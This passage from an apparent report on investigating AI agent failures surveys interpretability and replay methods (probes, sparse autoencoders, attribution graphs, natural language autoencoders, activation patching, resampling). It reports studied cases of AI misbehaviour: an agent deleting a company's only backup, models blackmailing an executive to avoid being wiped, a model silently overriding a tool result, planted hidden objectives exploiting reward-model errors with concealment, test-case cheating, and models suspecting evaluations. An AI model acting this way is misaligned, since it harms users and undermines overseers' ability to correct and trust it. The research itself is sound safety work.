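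Even gaps this small can make reinforcement learning collapse, as both He and Xin and colleagues found, because training uses the mismatched probabilities in update after update. An investigator only reads the numbers, so the errors don't build up. If the model strongly preferred deleting a folder to keeping it, recomputation should show the preference clearly. If the two options were nearly tied, recomputation may not show which was ahead at the time, and the immediate cause of the choice may be nothing more meaningful than how busy the server was.

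Recomputation also assumes that the original software worked properly. It shows what the weights compute from the recorded tokens on the investigator's machine. If a fault in the original server corrupted the calculation, the investigator will recover the activations the model should have had.

### Replaying an agent's surroundings

An agent acts on things outside the model, and saving the model doesn't save those things. In the hypothetical case of the agent that deleted a company's only backup, a rerun would start on a server where the backup no longer exists. The first command to list the files would return a different result, so the model would receive different tokens and might never reach the decision under investigation.

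The company could restore its own server from a snapshot if it had taken one before the accident. It could not restore someone else's website to an earlier state, unsend an email or make a person forget what happened next and reply again. Another AI agent is easier to replay than a person, but investigators would need its weights and inputs too, as well as the order in which the agents' messages and actions took effect. If two agents edit the same file, the result may depend on which one edits it first.

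One remedy is to replay recorded results. Software intercepts each command the agent issues and returns what the real tool returned the first time, so the model receives exactly what it received before. This takes few resources and is safe, because the commands don't run again and can't delete anything else. It works only while the agent keeps issuing the same commands. If the agent originally searched for "old backups" and now searches for "backup files", the recording has no result for the new search.

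Even a small chance of variation makes this a serious limitation. Qi and colleagues saw about 1% of tool commands change with the batch. If every command in a run had an independent 1% chance of changing, an agent that issued 50 commands would have about a 60% chance of repeating all of them. This is a rough guide, because real commands are not independent and some changes would be harmless. Batch-invariant software removes this source of variation. Cooper and colleagues mention debugging and undoing an agent's steps as uses of exact replay, but they address only replaying the model's part of a run.

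Investigators can also simulate the agent's surroundings, using a copy of the server with dummy files or a second language model that invents plausible results. A simulation can respond to commands that the agent never issued in the original run, so investigators can restart the agent repeatedly from the same point and count how often it deletes the backup, a method called resampling. But invented results can't show what the real website would have returned, and the agent may behave differently if a detail looks wrong.

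Recomputation avoids most of these problems. The results of every command reached the model as tokens, so investigators can recover the activations without a server, a website or another agent if the transcript contains the exact text the model received, including any results that software shortened. The transcript doesn't show what a tool did without reporting it, so investigators still need the server's logs to find out, for example, whether a command that returned an error had already deleted files.

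### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models, which overlapped in time. Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, even though it had the weights, the code and the servers.

The first fault, introduced on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

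The second was an incorrect setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Recomputing the probabilities on a correctly configured server could in principle help to diagnose such a case. If the unaltered weights gave the Thai word a very low probability there, the cause would more likely be the serving software than anything the model had learned.

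Engineers had the most trouble with the third. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and in some circumstances this method returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

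This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail one time and work the next. Engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short piece of code, which gave correct results when they ran it on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could read conversations that users had not reported, so they often lacked the prompts that had failed. Routine tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The problems involved three types of hardware and three different sets of symptoms, so the reports looked like random variation.

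Reading the weights would not have revealed any of these faults, because none of them was in the weights. Anthropic fixed the third by switching to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and doing more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. Engineers had confirmed the fault in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5. They could never reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

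## Reading a network's internal activations

Once investigators have recomputed a run, they can read every activation in it. No flight recorder provides such a complete record, but investigators still have to work out what the activations mean.

Consider a model with 80 layers that represents each token as a list of 8,192 values. Each layer reads this list and adds its own results to it, and researchers call the changing list the residual stream. An investigator who saves the list after every layer gets 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token. If an agent's transcript runs to 100,000 tokens, the total is

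80 × 8,192 × 100,000 ≈ 65.5 billion numbers

The residual stream values take up about 131 gigabytes at two bytes each. This total excludes the many intermediate values that each layer also computes.

A laptop can store that much, but the numbers aren't labelled. The FAA's 1987 rule required only 11 parameters on some aircraft, but an investigator who read the one for pitch knew what it measured and in what units. A value such as number 4,017 after layer 52 usually doesn't correspond to any single idea that a person would recognise.

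Schneider, Dangel and Hennig pointed out in *COCKPIT* (2021) that a programmer can look up any of a network's weights in an ordinary debugger, but that this rarely helps when training goes badly. They compared training a network to flying without instruments, and wrote software that condenses the numbers into a few charts. Researchers who study activations also have to condense them, and have several ways to do so.

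### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests for one property, which the investigator chooses in advance. To build one, researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run the model on both, and save an activation list h from one layer for each text. They then fit a list of weights v and a constant c so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + c)))

comes out near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the others. Here v·h means multiplying each value in h by the matching weight in v and adding up the products. The probe then gives a probability for any new activation. In the hypothetical case of the deleted backup, an investigator might train a probe on the names of important and unimportant files, and apply it at the point where the agent read the folder's name.

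A good check on a probe is to test it on examples unlike its training examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe for harmful requests on about 4,000 prompts, and it was nearly perfect on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding request in capital letters.

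A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. The harmful and harmless prompts in this project came from separate collections, and the researchers noticed formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to separate the two sets by their brackets, so the researchers removed these differences before the test.

Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain information about a property. The model may not have used that information, and to find out, investigators have to change the activations, for example by activation patching. They must also think of the right property to probe for and find labelled examples of it, which is hard when a failure is unlike any earlier one.

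### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. One half converts an activation list h into a much longer list f, in which nearly all the entries are zero. The other half rebuilds h from f:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + d

Training sets the numbers in W, D, b and d. In a common version, it minimises

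‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where the first term is the error in rebuilding h, the second penalises the use of many ingredients at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of f a feature. A language model then reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it, so the investigator gets a short list of labelled features for each token. For the deleted backup, the list might include a feature labelled "obsolete files".

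Researchers often judge SAEs by how accurately they rebuild activations and how well each feature's label predicts where the feature is active. Both scores can be good even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored similarly to SAEs trained on trained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial data whose true features they knew, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Nobody can calculate this percentage for a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

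Smith and colleagues ran a more practical test by trying to detect harmful requests using SAE features. A probe that used only one feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts similar to those in training, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The ordinary probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by the SAE than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, citing both these results and negative results from other groups.

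Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed this reading of the experiment, arguing that even an SAE that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not produce better probes, so researchers could learn little about SAEs in particular from the test. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs are to be justified on practical grounds, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests.

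The DeepMind researcher's argument counts against using SAEs as detectors in accident investigations, but SAEs may still help investigators decide what to look for. SAE features quickly led the DeepMind team to the stray brackets. This advantage may be small, though, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data sets.

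### Attribution graphs

While probes and SAEs describe one activation at a time, an attribution graph traces how some features lead to others and eventually to the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how researchers made such graphs for an 18-layer language model. They first trained components with more interpretable features to imitate part of each layer, then substituted them for the originals to build a replacement model. For a given prompt, researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They discard the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram.

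In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to investigate a misleading answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a software tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 492. Opus 4.6 had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on that.

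An attribution graph is a little like the wiring drawings the Columbia investigators used, but researchers have to infer a new graph for every prompt. The graph also describes the replacement model, which only approximates the real one, so researchers need to check it by altering features in the real model.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged what counted as satisfying themselves, and the examples they published came from the successes. An accident investigator can't switch to a different accident because it is easier to explain.

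### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main contribution was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, takes an activation list h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, takes only the description and tries to rebuild h. The researchers train both to reduce the average error

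L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

and report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To encourage readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, so it probably relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

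In another check, the researchers edited a description to change the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of the line suggested that the model would rhyme it with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

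NLAs have also helped researchers trace a fault to its cause in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such prompt, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious hint. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

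However, the descriptions often contain false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the rabbit couplet, where a description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt. An investigator can catch such an error by reading the prompt, but can't use the prompt to check a claim about what the model was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general topic were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might add plausible guesses with no basis in the activation.

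NLAs can also miss things. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and it has the chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and found signs of this suspicion less often than in the model's own text. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

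Another test was designed to see whether Claude would do something destructive while coding. In 16% of cases, Anthropic found signs in the descriptions that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never expressed this suspicion. Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers could show only that these signs tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic, and that they were rare in ordinary use.

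Writing one description takes about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript at just one layer would therefore take about 50 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which tokens to describe.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a real failure, so they can't easily score an explanation of it. Instead, they can plant a fault in a model and see whether someone else finds it.

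Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers during training. Some training documents described an invented University of Oxford study claiming that all reward models share 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

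Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that four teams then looked for the hidden objective and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

This result doesn't show that reading activations made the difference. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. When Marks and other Anthropic researchers later repeated the test with AI agents as investigators, SAEs helped only if the SAEs' training data included the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the SAEs may have been mainly a complicated way to search those documents.

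They tested this by training an SAE and an NLA on general text that didn't mention the study. They then gave the tools to an AI agent, which had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools.

The researchers also had earlier work showing that a layer just before the middle of the model was likely to contain the relevant information. A real investigation might not have this advantage. When the researchers trained NLAs for a later layer, the output included some of the odd preferences but not the reward models behind them.

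Access to the right training data helped agents more than any reading of activations. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, they often found the study almost immediately, and an NLA gave no further benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they tended to search the later stages first, but an NLA improved their results.

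### Comparing activations with what the model says

Sheshadri and colleagues planted a much wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made 10 guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

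An agent that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful set-up reached 58.0% and didn't require access to activations. A second language model wrote many varied texts, and the agent read how the target model continued them.

Five tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. An agent investigating a model can waste effort on irrelevant details or fail to understand a good clue. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles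 and code.

An experiment like this can make a tool look useful even when the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions according to a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given 10 facts about it. Some models were also trained to explain the real rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give no explanation. An AI agent saw 10 of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

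When the models gave honest explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which calculated how sensitive the answer was to each fact, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest there. These three methods mostly detected which facts were present and what they were. For example, they could show that the model had represented the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its decision.

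Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Suppose an observer has some of the model's past answers D, its explanation V and a new input X, and wants to predict the model's answer Y. If the observer also gets a tool's output W, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity *I* measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has the rest. If it is zero, the tool can't improve the prediction, however accurately it describes the activations.

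### How planting a fault affects the test

Training a model to have a particular fault can change it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a different method that did less damage to their general abilities. The more of these abilities a model recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its hidden rule, compared with the model's original version. Across 19 models from another collection, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Some tools may therefore work better on ordinary models than the published tests suggest.

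These tests can also overstate how well the tools work. Wang and colleagues found that training a network on invented documents to plant a behaviour can leave obvious traces in the activations, which make the behaviour easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own models. A fault that emerged gradually from large and varied training data might leave no such trace. The error rates from these tests are therefore an uncertain guide to how the tools would perform after a real accident.

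### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of tool on mistakes and other surprising behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read a short piece of code that generated random numbers and got the range of possible numbers wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

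The researchers ran many experiments of this kind, so they knew which changes to a prompt affected the model's behaviour. They then showed an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed change, and asked it to predict whether the behaviour would change. Some agents could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with three families of AI model making the predictions, and it did not change after another AI spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but in other cases they misled the agent or missed the relevant information.

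The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the researchers had changed and the behaviour in question. But they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change affected the behaviour. The agent had to infer the cause from ideas that appeared near each other, and it could often do that just as well from the transcript.

This test was demanding because a tool had to add something to what a strong AI model could already work out from the text. The test doesn't show that the descriptions were false. The researchers also let the agents read activations but not change the activations or the prompt, because an agent that could change either might have found the answer by running the experiment itself. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost them about $1 to $2.

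## Changing one thing and running the model again

Karvonen and colleagues found out why Gemma got its range of random numbers wrong by renaming two variables and running the model again. This was a counterfactual test, in which an investigator changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the failure still happens. With a language model, the investigator can change either the text the model reads or the activations it computes from that text.

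### Editing the text

Suppose an investigator suspects that the hypothetical agent deleted the company's backup because the folder was called "old_records". The investigator cuts the transcript just before the delete command, makes a copy with the name changed to "client_records" wherever it appears, and runs the model 100 times from each version. If the model deletes the folder 60 times under the original name and five times under the new one, the name made a large difference. The standard error of each percentage is at most about 5 points, so a drop from 60 to 55 could easily be due to chance.

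Where a rerun starts matters. *Beyond Skill Evolution*, a 2026 paper on how agents manage the information they keep in view, avoids rerunning the whole task because doing so takes a lot of computation and later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Its method holds the run fixed up to one decision and changes only what the model sees there.

Many published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a second language model reading the finished transcript and picking something to blame, without rerunning the agent. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites HORIZON, a project that used an AI judge to sort failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven categories but never restarted a run from the middle. The paper proposes that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should restart the same agent from the same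 saved state, changing only that part of the history.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best AI judges name the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. An agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In the backup case, the agent may have committed to the deletion when it wrote a plan 20 steps before the delete command, and a judge that blamed the command would miss this.

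Shah's method changes one step, lets the agent continue and measures how the outcomes shift. Sometimes two steps cause a failure only in combination, so Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages the difference each step makes when combined with every possible selection of the others. In an artificial example with two interacting steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave almost nothing to a third. The correct total was 0.91, which Shah knew because he had built the example. It is much simpler than a real agent.

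### Resampling written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and it often contains what looks like a motive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the stated motive made any difference in a well-known blackmail scenario. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then threaten to expose him.

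The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models. They cut each chain just before every sentence in turn and let the model continue 100 times. They then compared the outcomes with and without the sentence S:

importance(S) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here k runs over six possible outcomes, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. The probability of outcome k is pₖ when the model writes something different in meaning from S, and qₖ when S stays. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, so a sentence that doesn't change the probabilities scores zero.

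Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. Sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other kind. Removing them completely gave an importance score of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time. Sentences in which the model planned what to write to Kyle mattered more.

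Macar and colleagues think the model's statements about survival were closer to a rationalisation of its choice than a cause of it. They also note that they tested only the text. A model's activations might represent a wish to survive that influences its choice whether or not it writes the wish down.

Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted increasingly long portions of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider.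 The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. An investigator looking for the one sentence where the reasoning went wrong might not find it, even though the failure had a clear cause in the input.

Resampling also works badly on sentences that the context makes almost inevitable. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that resampling some kinds of sentence, such as steps in a calculation, usually produces a similar sentence. The investigator then has few examples of what happens without that content.

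### Editing the activations

An investigator can also leave the text alone and change the numbers inside the network. The crudest method is removal, which researchers call ablation. It replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many texts. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers v to the activations h, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 in this way when they changed the rhyme it was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse".

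The effect of removing an activation is hard to interpret because the activation can carry several kinds of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the text is in English, that it states where something is, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting them to zero may remove all of this information at once.

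Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces only some of the activations in one run with those from another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs the same prompt about the Colosseum but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to switch the answer to the other landmark's city. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the language and type of sentence can't explain the change.

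Researchers can express the result as the share of the behavioural difference that the patch restores:

E = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base)

The letter m stands for some measure of behaviour. The source run supplies the activations, and the base run receives them.

For the deleted backup, m could be the model's score for the token "delete" minus its score for "keep". Suppose m is 3 when the folder is called "old_records" and −1 when it is called "client_records". The investigator runs the second version but inserts the activations from the first at the folder's name, in one layer, and m rises to 2. Then

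E = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

so the patch restores 75% of the difference. But if "delete" and "keep" are the only two candidates, these scores correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for "delete". Calculated from the probabilities, the same patch restores about 89%.

Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only one could mislead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which measure they chose and how they altered the prompt. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a ten-step checklist for reviewing such results, which includes repeating some of the patches and trying other measures, random seeds and prompts.

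The direction of the patch matters too, because an investigator who patches in only one direction can miss a real cause. Copying activations from the failed run into a harmless one tests whether they are enough to produce the failure, while copying from the harmless run into the failed one tests whether the failure depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic to show why the answers can differ. Suppose the agent deletes a folder only if it represents the folder as old and itself as having permission. Inserting one of these representations into a run that has neither changes nothing, but removing either from the failed run stops the deletion. If either were sufficient by itself, inserting one would cause the deletion, and removing only one from the failed run would not prevent it.

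### What reruns cost

Columbia's investigators had few suitable wing panels and could fire at each one only once. Investigators of a model can easily copy its weights, and experiments on a copy don't damage the original. They can also repeat the same trial many times and count how often each outcome occurs, which shows whether the agent nearly always deletes the backup or did so by bad luck.

Rare failures still take many reruns. If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the investigator needs

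(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, an investigator needs about 3,000 reruns if it happens once in a thousand runs, and about 3 million if it happens once in a million. If 3,000 reruns produce no failure, the investigator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

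Finding the cause of a rare failure takes far more runs than seeing it once. Suppose an edit to the prompt halves the failure rate, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the investigator would need about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a dollar a run, the comparison would cost about $94,000.

A transcript of the failure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to reproduce it. Suppose only one run in 500 reaches the point where the agent considers clearing the folder, and half of those end in deletion, so the overall failure rate is one in 1,000. Five reruns from that point in the transcript give a 97% chance of seeing the deletion again. The investigators of the Boeing 737 rudder could not put an aircraft back into the state it was in a second before the fault. The reruns can't give the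 overall failure rate, though, because they don't show how often an agent would reach the restart point.

Detailed tests of reasoning take more computation. Testing a chain of 50 sentences with 100 continuations per sentence takes 5,000 reruns. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation the main limitation of their method, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. Accident investigations take place after the failure, so the computation is less of an obstacle for them.

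### When other components compensate

A component may have contributed to a failure even if the failure still occurs after an investigator removes it, because another component can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which removing one of a language model's attention layers caused another layer to compensate. This surprised the researchers because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so trains a network to work with missing parts.

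Heimersheim and Nanda cite that research for the estimate that the backup makes up about 70% of the loss. If a component normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect in Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1 million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on. The researchers disrupted the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, one at a time. Many heads in the later layers had some backup, but the repair was incomplete.

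Heimersheim and Nanda argue that an important component usually remains visible because the repair is incomplete. However, the smaller drop is easier to miss when investigating one failure than when averaging over a million tokens. Patching in the other direction helps, because inserting the activations of either the main component or its backup may be enough to produce the behaviour. Aircraft also have backup systems, but investigators can find them in the aircraft's drawings.

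### Edits that create unnatural states

De Havilland's fatigue test misled the company's designers because they had already overloaded the cabin section, which left the metal in a condition unlike that of any Comet in service. Edits to a network can mislead in a similar way. An ablation may set an activation to zero when it is never zero in normal use, and the model's response then shows how it behaves in a state it would never otherwise reach.

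*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make a model behave abnormally, and suggests that the resulting explanations may therefore be unreliable. It recommends replacing words in the prompt with similar ones. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer activations from a real, closely matched prompt to zeros or averages, partly because the matched activations disturb the model less.

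Edits to the text can be unnatural too. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or an alternative plan. When they wrote the sentences themselves, or took them from another model or another context, the effects were mostly close to zero. When they instead resampled the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effects were larger, and in some cases blackmail was eliminated. In the blackmail scenario, the model's next few words showed no reaction to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of those it had produced itself.

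If an investigator inserts "this folder may be the only backup" into an agent's reasoning and the agent deletes the folder anyway, that does not show that the thought makes no difference. The agent might have reacted to the same thought in words that fitted its own reasoning. The investigator can instead resample the reasoning until the model produces such a sentence itself, but this takes more work and fails if the model almost never does.

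### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even when every test succeeds, more than one explanation may fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. In their first example, a network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network might calculate this in different ways, checking either for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

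The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that could perform the task without the rest, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 that fitted per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Most were incompatible with one another.

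They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all. Patching is one such intervention, so more patches of the same sort would not have shown which algorithm the network used.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained one network on several functions at once, though it stopped falling significantly after four. This gives some hope for language models, which do many things with the same weights. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly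 from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if people can use it to predict what the model will do and work out how to change it. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which one group of researchers warned that interventions could activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Another group answered that their method's explanations still let them predict and control the model.

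This reply is strong when the investigator is looking for the immediate cause of one failure. If 50 circuits all imply that the agent would have left a folder with a different name alone, the investigator can report this without choosing among them. Similarly, the NTSB recommended a redundant rudder system without knowing which condition had jammed the valve. The choice matters more when the circuits imply different behavior on untested inputs, because one of those inputs may cause the next failure.

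Researchers could also set stricter standards for explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit remained even when they preferred the simplest. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, and checking it with several different kinds of test. These requirements should reduce the number of candidates, though nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

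Finding a circuit is a hard computational problem. A network with 300 removable parts has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of them, too many for any computer to try. A cleverer search could avoid trying them all, but Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analyzed the problem mathematically and found many versions of it intractable. Méloux and colleagues think this difficulty may fundamentally limit how fully researchers can explain networks.

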